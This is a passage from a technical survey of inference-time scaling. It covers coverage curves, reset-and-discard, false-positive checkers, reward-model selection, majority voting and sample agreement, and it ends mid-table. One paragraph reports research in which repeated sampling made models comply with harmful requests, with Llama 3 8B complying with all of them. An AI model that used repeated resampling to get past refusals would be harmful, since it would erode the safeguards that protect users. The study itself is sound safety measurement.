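Brown and colleagues showed in 2024 that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rises slowly with more attempts in mathematics, programming and formal proofs. An agent using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH with 10,000 attempts. Coverage often grew by a similar amount each time the number of attempts multiplied by ten, and a power law fitted the logarithm of coverage well in most cases, but they did not explain why.

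Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, showed that a Beta distribution of difficulty produces such curves, and fitted exponents of around 0.35 to the data from Brown and colleagues. Levi also fitted a model in which all tasks are equally hard and attempts are correlated, so that k attempts count as fewer than k independent ones. This model also matched the data well at large k. We therefore can't tell from a coverage curve alone whether tasks differ in difficulty or attempts depend on one another.

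In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, and attempts to make several leading models comply with 159 harmful requests. On each task, the miss rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected if attempts are independent and q is fixed. Only the average over tasks followed a power law. Together with the near-zero within-task dependence that Bay and Yearick measured, this is strong evidence that the average success rate climbs slowly because tasks differ in difficulty.

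Schaeffer and colleagues also proved when a power law appears. For large k,

−log(coverage) ≈ A × k^(−b)

if and only if the density of q near zero is approximately proportional to q^(b−1). (The "only if" part needs some mild regularity assumptions.) When coverage is close to 1, −log(coverage) is almost the same as the miss rate.

After k attempts at each task, a model has probably solved the tasks with q well above 1/k and probably failed to solve those with q well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with q below 1/k, which is proportional to k^(−b) if the density has this form.

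The Beta distribution meets the condition with b = α. World C does not, because none of its tasks has a q below 0.26, so its miss rate eventually shrinks by 26% with every attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues found an exception in a real model, Llama 3 8B, which complied with every harmful request within the available number of attempts. Its requests did not cluster near q = 0, so the attack success rate rose faster than a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that if the density of q vanishes fast enough near zero, the miss rate falls faster than any power of k.

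Forecasts of coverage at large k therefore depend on how many tasks have very small success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend fitting a distribution to the observed success rates and calculating the coverage curve from it. On simulated data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the curve.

### Tasks that no number of attempts solves

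Some tasks may have q = 0. If their share is π₀, coverage can approach 1 − π₀ but never exceed it.

A hard core of impossible tasks also changes what to do after a failure. In the earlier population with the same μ and ρ as World C, q is about 0.92 on 87% of tasks and 0 on the rest. One failure there raises the probability that the task is impossible from 13% to 65%, and a second raises it to 96%. A third attempt then succeeds about 4% of the time, compared with 26% in World C.

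It's hard to establish that q is exactly zero. Brown and colleagues ran eight Pythia models on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and none of them solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. But 10,000 failures on a problem are compatible with a q of up to about 0.03%. Brown and colleagues also note that a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem. In practice, "impossible" usually means that q is too small to make a success likely in any realistic number of attempts.

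With fewer samples, which tasks go unsolved depends partly on chance. When *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026) repeated its tests with different random seeds, tasks with low success rates moved in and out of the solved set, but the total number solved changed comparatively little. A faulty answer key can also make a task look impossible, which is how Brown and colleagues explain the larger Llama model's failure to reach full coverage on GSM8K.

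Very large values of k also make coverage less informative about reliability. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as k grows without limit, coverage approaches the share of tasks with q above zero. A task the model solves once in a million attempts then counts as much as one it always solves.

### Where to spend the next attempt

After a model fails a task, another attempt at it is less likely to succeed, on average, than a first attempt at a new task from the same population. With many tasks and a limited budget, it is therefore better to try a new task than to retry a failed one.

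Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, turn this into a method called reset-and-discard. The model attempts each task once, drops the ones it has solved, and starts another round with the rest. They prove that, among methods that use independent attempts and don't know in advance which tasks are hard, moving on after every failure is best, whatever the distribution of difficulty.

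An alternative to reset-and-discard is to work on each task until it is solved. If α is below 1, as it is for most of the models and benchmarks with published fits, the expected number of attempts per task is then infinite. A few nearly impossible tasks use up most of the attempts, and the number of tasks solved in t attempts grows only as t^α. With reset-and-discard and a large supply of tasks, the number solved grows in proportion to t.

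Reset-and-discard can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. On GSM8K, a small Llama model solved 81% of problems in the first round, compared with 34% when it used the same number of attempts to finish each problem before starting the next. On SWE-bench Lite, reset-and-discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve the same share of tasks. These comparisons somewhat favour reset-and-discard, because few engineers would let an agent retry one task without limit, but the proof also covers policies that give up after a fixed number of attempts. The method does not help when one particular task must be solved.

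### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Unlike proof assistants, which rarely accept a wrong proof, test suites often accept wrong code. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that such false positives cap accuracy no matter how many times the model retries.

Suppose a checker accepts a correct attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The system retries until the checker accepts something. On a task with success rate q, the accepted answer is correct with probability

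P = tq / (tq + f(1 − q))

The chance P that an accepted answer is correct doesn't depend on the number of earlier rejections, because each attempt is a fresh draw. Iyengar gives the chance of returning a correct answer within k attempts as P × (1 − (1 − s)^k), where s = tq + f(1 − q) is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt. Here q is the chance that an attempt is correct, t is the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but can't raise the chance of returning a correct answer above P. If the checker sometimes rejects correct answers, t is lower and the checker takes more attempts on average to accept one. P also falls, unless the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

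Suppose the checker in World C accepts every correct attempt and 10% of wrong ones. Retries can then raise the success rate to at most 99.8% on easy tasks and 78% on hard ones, or 94% overall. The more attempts it takes to get an accepted answer, the less likely that answer is to be correct. An answer accepted on the first attempt is wrong 2.4% of the time, compared with 22% for one accepted on the fourth, because three rejections make it almost certain that the task is hard. The effect is worse if some tasks are impossible, because this checker will eventually accept a wrong answer to each of them, whereas a perfect checker would accept none.

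Stroebl and colleagues measured how often incorrect programs pass a checker on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the checker, then graded the accepted programs with the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted them to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

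Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests but fail the larger suites. For several models, accuracy with unlimited retries would still be lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct.

Part of the difference between models is arithmetic. With t and f fixed, a lower q gives a lower P, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also derives. A larger share of weaker models' accepted answers would therefore be wrong even if their mistakes were no harder to catch. In fact, Iyengar found that the tests were more likely to accept a wrong program if it came from a stronger model. Stronger models' accepted answers are still more reliable because these models make fewer mistakes.

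The best limit on attempts also depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that was accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though making more attempts carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, it was better not to try at all. For some models, such as Code Llama, false positives increased more gradually, and the best limit was much higher when the penalty was small.

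They also fitted a model with two levels of difficulty to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. An attempt is correct 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. Accuracy is 56% with one attempt and can't rise above 72% however many retries are allowed. On the hard tasks, each attempt has a 22% chance of producing a wrong program that passes, compared with 13% for a correct one. Once the easy tasks are done, continuing is therefore worthwhile only if the harm from accepting a wrong program is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct one.

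These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the ceiling applies to any model that makes mistakes the checker can miss. It matters less with few attempts. Iyengar proves that false positives lower the chance of success within k attempts by at most k times the average value of f. If f averages 1%, ignoring false positives overstates the chance of success within five attempts by at most five percentage points.

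### Choosing with a learned scorer

When no test exists, best-of-n often relies on a reward model (a model trained to score answers) or a language model acting as a judge. More attempts produce more correct answers, but also more wrong ones that might get a high score.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses best-of-n as a contest between correct and wrong answers. If each attempt is correct with probability q, about nq of n attempts are correct and n(1 − q) are wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With two attempts, it helps if a correct answer usually scores higher than a wrong one, but with many attempts only the extreme high scores matter.

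Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves with means m_c and m_w and standard deviations s_c and s_w. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

n* = exp((m_c − m_w)² / (2(s_w − s_c)²))

For example, if correct answers score one point higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, n* is about 23. If correct answers dominate the highest scores instead, accuracy approaches 100%, but the error rate falls roughly as a power of n, even on a single task. With a perfect checker, it would fall exponentially.

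Iyengar derives a more general limit that doesn't assume normal distributions. As the number of samples, n, grows, accuracy on a task approaches the share of the highest-scoring answers that are correct.

This share can be very low if the scorer has the same blind spots as the model that generated the answers. Suppose the scorer works perfectly on World C's easy tasks, but on the hard ones it scores the model's typical mistake above the right answer. Best-of-3 then succeeds on a hard task only if all three attempts are correct, which happens 1.8% of the time. Overall accuracy falls from 80% with a single attempt to 75%, although coverage is 90%.

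Bay and Yearick place real reward models between a perfect checker, which would reach full coverage, and a scorer that favours the most common answer, which does no better than a vote. But a scorer can do worse than a vote if it scores unusual wrong answers highest, as in the declining case Yano and colleagues describe.

The gap between coverage and selection was wide in early tests. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Among their selection methods, which included a reward model, the largest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

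Using several scorers helps if they make different mistakes. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined up to 33 reward models and judges, whose individual success rates differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points. Their method, Weaver, estimates each scorer's reliability from very few labelled examples and weights its scores accordingly. With answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it averaged 87.7% accuracy on reasoning and mathematics tasks, well above majority voting.

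Weaver's estimates assume that the scorers err independently once we know whether an answer is right. Iyengar's data contradict this for judges in mathematics, since a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among judges accepts more of the answers that most of them already favoured, right or wrong. This lowers the ceiling if it increases acceptances of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptances of right ones. Iyengar found that it did so on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

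Other recent tests show that specialised scorers can do much better than simple rules. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a trained scorer on 32 attempts at each of 3,483 Countdown puzzles, which require combining numbers to reach a target. The scorer chose a wrong answer 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for majority voting. The test included only puzzles with at least one correct and one wrong attempt, so its error rate excludes puzzles the model never solved. *HSRM* (2026) tested a scorer that reads the generating model's internal activations. With eight attempts per problem, it beat the best simple rule, such as choosing the most confident answer, in 12 of 16 settings and lost in two.

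A scorer can also look better than it is if it gives higher scores to attempts at easier tasks. On software issues from SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that a scorer ranked a random correct attempt above a random wrong one 79% of the time across all tasks, but 75% of the time when both attempts were at the same task. Only the second figure matters for best-of-n, which chooses among attempts at the same task.

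On long agent tasks, small scoring errors can change which run is chosen. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined scores that GPT-5.6 Luna gave to runs on 36 command-line tasks, each with both successful and failed runs. The median gap between scores was 0.049, and on 14 tasks it was below 0.02. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which introduced this scoring method, reports that finer scales, repeated scoring and separate scores for each criterion all improve the choice. Repeated scoring can average out random variation in a judge's scores, but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

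## When does majority voting raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

Majority voting returns the most common answer among the samples, so it needs no checker or scorer. It raises accuracy on tasks where the model's most common answer is right, and lowers it on tasks where a wrong answer is more common than the right one. The effect on average accuracy depends on how many tasks of each kind there are and how much voting changes accuracy on each.

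*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which replaces greedy decoding (sampling at temperature 0) with the most common final answer among several written-out solutions. With 40 solutions per problem, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gains were smaller elsewhere, such as 1.7 points for the same model on a test of common sense, but accuracy did not fall in any of the main results. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to its solution did not improve PaLM's GSM8K result. Accuracy was 74.1% with an adjustment for the solution's length and 59.9% without one.

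Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because correct lines of reasoning should tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones should reach different answers. This is often true, but voting fails when it is not.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Self-consistency resembles a jury vote, and Condorcet's jury theorem seems to justify it. Suppose each juror is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the jury decides between two options by majority. As the jury grows, its accuracy rises toward 100% if p is above one half and falls toward zero if p is below one half.

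Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a version with numbers. For p above one half and an odd number n of jurors, the majority is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

A majority of 101 jurors reaches the right verdict about 98% of the time if p = 0.6 and about 2% of the time if p = 0.4. When p is near one half, accuracy changes slowly as jurors are added. At p = 0.55, the formula guarantees an error rate below 0.1% only with about 1,400 jurors or more.

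Fresh attempts at a single task meet the theorem's independence condition, and the right value for p is that task's own success rate q. The theorem then predicts that voting will help on tasks with q above one half and hurt on tasks with q below it. Using the model's average accuracy μ as p assumes that every task has the same success rate, but a model with an average accuracy of 80% can have many tasks with q below one half.

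### A vote approaches the model's most common answer

The same reasoning applies to tasks with any number of possible answers. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof, which goes roughly as follows.

1. On a fixed task, each attempt gives answer a with some probability p(a), independently of the other attempts.
2. As the number of attempts grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches its probability, by the law of large numbers.
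3. The answer with the highest probability therefore ends up with the most votes.
4. If that answer is right, the vote's chance of success approaches 1. If it is wrong, the chance approaches 0, even though the right answer keeps turning up among the attempts.

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives one example where majority voting raises accuracy and one where it lowers accuracy, both from GPT-3.5 judging factual claims. On the first claim, the model chose the right verdict 67% of the time, so a vote with enough attempts would almost always be right. On the second, it chose the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a vote of a hundred attempts would be right only about 1% of the time.

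Over many tasks, voting accuracy therefore approaches the share of tasks on which the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling. Extra attempts cannot change it, because it depends only on the model's answer probabilities.

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, prove that the number of attempts needed to identify the most common answer grows as one over the square of its lead in frequency over the second most common, so halving the lead requires about four times as many attempts. Their method stops as soon as one answer has a convincing lead. On a set of 500 competition problems, it matched the accuracy of a fixed hundred attempts per problem with an average of about ten. Stopping early reduces the number of attempts needed to find the most common answer, but does not make that answer more likely to be right. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes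 Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the same point by describing plurality voting as a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most common answer.

### A vote between two answers

The three imaginary worlds from earlier show how much the spread of difficulty matters. As a reminder, q is 0.8 on every task in World A, either 1 or 0 in World B, and either 0.98 or 0.26 in World C. If every task has only two possible answers, voting gives these accuracies:

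| Votes | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 0.791 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.800 | 0.779 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.800 | 0.750 |

In World C, a majority vote over three samples raises accuracy on easy tasks from 98% to 99.9%, which adds 1.4 points to the average. On hard tasks it lowers accuracy from 26% to 17%, which subtracts 2.3 points. Average accuracy therefore falls from 80% to 79.1%, while someone who assumed independent errors would expect it to rise to 89.6%.

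Majority voting can approach 100% accuracy even when errors are correlated. Aksu proves that, as the number of votes grows without limit, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that shared circumstances push every voter's accuracy below one half. Here the shared circumstance is the task. Suppose q is 0.6 on half of the tasks and 1 on the other half. Average accuracy is again 80%, and the same-task correlation ρ is 0.25. No task has a q below one half, so voting approaches 100%, but more slowly than in World A. Three votes reach only 82.4%.

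### When extra votes first help and then hurt

As more answers are added to a vote, gains on easy questions can come before losses on hard ones. Chen and colleagues took majority votes of up to 1,000 GPT-3.5 answers to each of 500 fact-checking questions. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, both in a plain vote and when a model first filtered out answers it judged wrong.

To explain this, they analysed a mix of easy and hard tasks with two possible answers. Going from 2M − 1 votes to 2M + 1 changes the success rate on a task by an amount proportional to

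(2q − 1) × [q(1 − q)]^M

The first factor is positive on easy tasks and negative on hard ones. The second shrinks with more votes, most slowly when q is near one half. Majority-vote accuracy therefore keeps changing on the tasks with q closest to one half after it has leveled off on the others.

Suppose 60% of tasks have q = 0.85 and 40% have q = 0.4. A single attempt scores 67%, three votes 70.4%, five votes 71.1% and seven votes 70.9%. By then the easy tasks have little left to gain, while the hard ones are still getting worse, and accuracy eventually falls to 60%. The opposite pattern is also possible. If half of the tasks have q = 0.65 and half have q = 0.1, three votes do slightly worse than one, but accuracy later climbs from 37.5% to 50%. (Chen and colleagues' printed theorem has one of its conditions the wrong way round, but their simulations show both patterns.)

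A trial with three or five votes can therefore be misleading about whether fifty would raise or lower accuracy. A mixture of easy and hard tasks also does not always produce a peak in accuracy. Komiyama and colleagues found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was more accurate with a hundred votes than with ten on all four of their benchmarks.

### What two attempts per task reveal about a vote

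Predicting exactly how a vote will affect accuracy requires the distribution of q, and measuring that distribution would take many attempts per task. Liu shows that two attempts per task, each marked right or wrong, are enough to bound the accuracy of a majority vote of any size. The bounds apply to tasks with two possible answers, or to votes that count as correct only when more than half of the attempts are right.

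Three votes are the simplest case.

1. The majority is right if all three attempts are right, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). Together these make 3q² − 2q³.
2. Averaged over tasks, this is 3ν − 2E[q³]. The two-attempt table gives ν, the chance that both attempts are right, so only E[q³] is unknown.
3. For given values of μ and ν, E[q³] is smallest when some tasks are impossible and the rest are equally easy. It is largest when some tasks are certain successes and the rest are equally hard.
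4. Substituting these two extremes gives the lowest and highest possible accuracy:

lowest = μ + s × [2μ(1 − ρ) − 1]

highest = μ + s × [2μ + 2ρ(1 − μ) − 1]

Here s = μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ), which is half the share of tasks on which two attempts disagree. The bounds are never more than 12.5 percentage points apart. In World C they are 77.7% and 85.3%, and the true value of 79.1% is near the lower bound. The earlier population with the same two-attempt table, in which 13% of tasks are impossible and q is about 0.92 on the others, reaches the upper bound.

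For larger votes, Liu proves that some mix of at most three kinds of task always gives the lowest possible accuracy, and another such mix gives the highest. A computer can therefore find these bounds without checking every possible distribution. Only odd numbers of votes matter, because a system that breaks ties at random is no more accurate with two votes than with one, or with four than with three.

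The formula for the lowest accuracy also shows when three votes are certain to help. If μ is above one half, a gain is guaranteed only if

ρ < 1 − 1/(2μ)

At μ = 0.8 the limit is 0.375, and even for a nearly perfect model it is below 0.5. Many correlations measured on real tasks are higher. Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, for example, does meet the condition, with μ = 0.93 and ρ = 0.41 against a limit of 0.46. A majority vote over three samples would score between 93.4% and 96.5%, though the uncertainty in ρ extends above the limit.

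When the condition fails, voting may still help, but the two-attempt results are also compatible with a population in which it doesn't. Liu tested the bounds with three small open models at three temperatures, on two sets of yes-or-no questions. In all 18 combinations, the observed accuracies with three and five votes fell within the predicted ranges, after allowing for sampling error. None of the combinations met the condition for a guaranteed gain, yet several gained. Qwen2.5-7B, which had the highest single-attempt accuracy, gained at most 0.17 points from five votes, while some less accurate models gained more, especially at higher temperatures.

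With voting, a weaker model can therefore score higher than a stronger one. A model with q = 0.7 on every task scores 70% with one attempt and 83.7% with five votes, while World B's model scores 80% with any number of votes.

Two attempts provide much less information about unlimited voting, because the limit depends on whether q is above or below one half on each task. World C's two-attempt table also fits a population where the model always solves 67% of tasks, never solves 7%, and succeeds about half the time on the remaining 25%. Unlimited voting scores 93% if q is slightly above one half on those borderline tasks, and 67% if it is slightly below.

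### Why scattered errors help a vote

Open-ended questions allow many different wrong answers, which makes plurality voting more forgiving than requiring a strict majority. *Slim-SC* (2025) explains that the right answer can win with q below one half, as long as it is more common than any other answer.

Suppose a model is right on 30% of attempts and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers. In forty attempts, the right answer would get about twelve votes and each wrong answer about three. The right answer would almost always win a plurality, though it would rarely get more than half of the votes. But if one wrong answer had a probability of 40%, the right answer would usually lose, even though the model would still be right on 30% of attempts.

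The choice between strict majority and plurality voting makes a large difference in real data. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was right on about 27% of its attempts at 500 MATH problems. Bay and Yearick found that q was above one half on only 20% of the problems, so a strict majority rule would have done worse than a single attempt. Plurality voting reached 45%, and more than half of its correct answers were on problems that the model usually got wrong.

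On multiple-choice questions, a model's errors can spread over only a few wrong answers. Komiyama and colleagues compared single attempts with majority voting over an effectively unlimited number of attempts, estimated from at least 80 per problem. They tested six models on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting raised accuracy by an average of 12 points on AIME and 4.5 points on GPQA. The tests also differ in other ways, so the answer format may explain only part of this gap.

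Published advice sometimes leaves out the condition that the right answer must be the model's most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists steadily increasing accuracy as a property of self-consistency, but its explanation of why voting works covers only tasks where the model is usually right or its errors are spread across different answers.

### How far voting falls short of coverage

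Coverage is what a perfect checker could achieve with the same attempts. Bay and Yearick compared it with plurality voting in published logs.

| Benchmark | Model | Attempts per problem | One attempt | Plurality vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 70B | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.2 1B | 256 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

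Majority voting was more accurate than a single attempt in all three cases. But on 13% of the GSM8K problems, the 8-billion-parameter model produced the right answer at least once and that answer lost the vote. For the small model on MATH-500, this happened on 43% of problems. Its voting accuracy on MATH-500 had almost stopped improving by 64 attempts, while coverage kept rising.

Almost no method of choosing an answer could close this gap completely. A problem counts as covered if just one of 10,000 attempts succeeds, even by luck, and one correct answer among thousands of wrong ones is very hard to pick out without a reliable checker.

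More capable models also benefit from voting on average. Komiyama and colleagues tested 11 open reasoning models, most of them from 2025, on mathematics and science questions. Voting with an unlimited number of samples beat a single attempt in all 35 combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-OSS-20B improved from 74.4% to 90.0% on AIME 2025, and from 64.2% to 72.2% on GPQA Diamond. The smallest gain was 0.3 points, for a model that already got 94.7% of its MATH-500 answers right. When they compared ways of choosing among five of GPT-OSS-20B's answers on AIME 2025, voting also did better than the reward models and language-model judges.

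These results show that the right answer is often the most common one on such benchmarks, even when q is low. The averages do not show how many questions had lower accuracy with voting.

### How most questions can lose while the average rises

Bahuguna (2026) counted those questions in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*. The study drew 64 answers to every GPQA Diamond question from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each question, it compared the expected accuracy of a 64-vote plurality with that of a single attempt.

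Bahuguna first explored 47 of the questions, then publicly fixed a prediction before analysing the other 151: voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of them for both models. The actual shares were 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Over all 198 questions, the results were:

| Model | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | One attempt | 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
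| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Voting therefore hurt on most questions but still raised average accuracy, because the gains were larger than the losses. If a single sample is correct with probability q, voting can raise the success rate from q to 1 when the most common answer is right, and can lower it from q to 0 when that answer is wrong. The loss is at most q, so it is small on questions the model rarely answers correctly.

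For example, suppose q is 0.15 on 60% of questions, where a wrong answer is the most common, and 0.65 on the other 40%, where the right answer is the most common. A single attempt scores 35% on average. Voting over unlimited samples scores 40%, although it lowers the success rate on 60% of the questions. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss from voting on any question was 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70 points.

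Low accuracy also partly explains a high share of harmed questions. When a vote nearly always gets a question wrong but a single attempt would sometimes get it right, the question counts as harmed. Qwen's 64-vote accuracy was 36.9%, so the vote failed about 63% of the time, and it's not surprising that 56.6% of questions got worse. Someone who wants the highest average score should still vote in this situation, unless they can tell in advance which questions voting will harm. Using the answer key to choose between one attempt and 64 votes for each question would have raised accuracy to 46.2% for Qwen and 41.0% for Llama. These figures don't show whether agreement among the answers could guide that choice without a key.

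The average gain was also less reliable than the overall figures suggest. On the 151 held-out questions, Qwen scored 31.8% with or without voting, so its improvement came from the 47 exploratory questions, which were easier. Llama improved on the held-out questions, from 25.2% to 30.5%, but its single-attempt accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Stronger models cannot show this pattern to the same extent. With unlimited votes, accuracy can fall only on questions where the most common answer is wrong. Komiyama and colleagues report a figure of 72.2% for GPT-OSS-20B on the same benchmark, so accuracy can fall on at most about 28% of the questions.

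## Does agreement among samples show that an answer is right?

Agreement among samples is evidence that an answer is right, but the strength of that evidence varies widely. On competition mathematics, agreement separates right answers from wrong ones well. On hard multiple-choice science questions, some models are wrong about half the time even when four out of five samples agree.

Engineers use agreement as a confidence score because it needs neither an answer key nor a second model. A system can return an answer when its samples agree, and otherwise draw more samples, pass the question to a larger model or ask a person. The score is only useful if a model's wrong answers to a question tend to differ from one sample to the next.

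### Why agreement carries information

Consider two samples on a task with success rate q. Both are right with probability q², and then they agree. Both are wrong with probability (1 − q)², and then they agree only if they give the same wrong answer. Call the chance of that c, the coincidence rate of wrong answers. If c is the same on every task, averaging over tasks gives

P(right | agree) = ν / (ν + c(1 − 2μ + ν))

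where μ is the average success rate and ν is the chance that both samples are right.

In World C, where a single sample is right 80% of the time, agreement between two samples raises the chance of a right answer to 98% if two wrong answers match one time in ten. With only two possible answers, wrong answers always match, so agreement raises the chance only to 84%. More samples help here. An answer that all ten samples share is right 98% of the time, because even on World C's hard tasks the model rarely gives the same wrong answer ten times in a row.

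This fails if the model always gives the same wrong answer to some questions. In the earlier population with the same μ and ρ as World C, q is about 0.92 on 87% of tasks and 0 on the rest. Suppose the model repeats one wrong answer on each impossible task. Ten samples are then unanimous on every impossible task, but on fewer than half of the others, because at least one of the ten is often wrong. A unanimous answer is right only 74% of the time, compared with 80% for a single sample taken without checking agreement.

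### Errors that repeat every time

Tan and colleagues named such failures "self-consistent errors" in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They drew fifteen samples per question and counted an error as self-consistent if every sample was wrong and had the same meaning as the model's temperature-0 answer. They then tested semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports their results as AUROC, which here is the chance that a random wrong answer has higher entropy than a random right one. Semantic entropy scored 0.88 on other errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Self-consistent errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

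The low score follows partly from the definition of self-consistent errors. They show the highest possible agreement, so an agreement measure calculated from the same samples can't rank right answers above them, and its AUROC can't exceed 0.5. How often these errors occur matters more than the low score.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured how often all eight samples from a model gave the same wrong answer to questions about financial reports. This happened on 19% of questions for Qwen3-8B, 14% for Gemma-2-9B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a second set of financial questions, the share was between 4% and 7%. Qwen was the most accurate of the three models on the first set, but its samples were unanimous on 82% of questions, compared with 36% for Llama. A unanimous answer was therefore wrong 23% of the time for Qwen and 14% of the time for Llama.

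A model can fail a question repeatedly without giving the same wrong answer each time. *MortarBench* (2026) gave models two versions of the documents for each question about a mortgage application. A Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to err on the second version after an error on the first as after a success. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a Mistral model. The paper concludes that most errors come from false beliefs rather than chance. But differences in difficulty between questions are enough to produce such ratios. In World C the ratio is 8.7, even if the model gives a different wrong answer every time it fails. To show that a model has a stable false belief, a study has to compare its wrong answers.

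### How much agreement reveals

The largest test of agreement as a confidence score, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), used 265,000 samples. They came from 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Agreement was positively correlated with the majority answer being right in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond, which has four-option questions, and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, where there are many more possible wrong answers.

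Agreement was the least informative about correctness for the largest model, GPT-4.1. On 77% of GPQA questions, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Its majority answer was wrong on 52% of all questions, so high agreement only slightly lowered the chance of error. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but its accuracy was about the same. The course did not record exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions and again found that the larger model had higher agreement at equal accuracy. In a small test with Claude models, Opus 4.7 had at least 80% agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

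Strong recent models make fewer mistakes, but many of their mistakes are still consistent. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of financial exam questions, for example reworded, translated or with the options reordered. They measured consistency across these versions, not across fresh samples of one prompt. Of all errors, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

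The 60% figure can make consistency seem less useful than it is, because about 90% of all answers were that consistent. Keeping only the consistent answers lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The other answers were wrong 34% of the time.

The same comparison is possible for several of these studies and for Bahuguna's two small models on GPQA. Some figures in the table were calculated by subtraction from published shares.

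| Model and questions | Rule for a consistent answer | Share consistent | Wrong overall | Wrong if consistent | Wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
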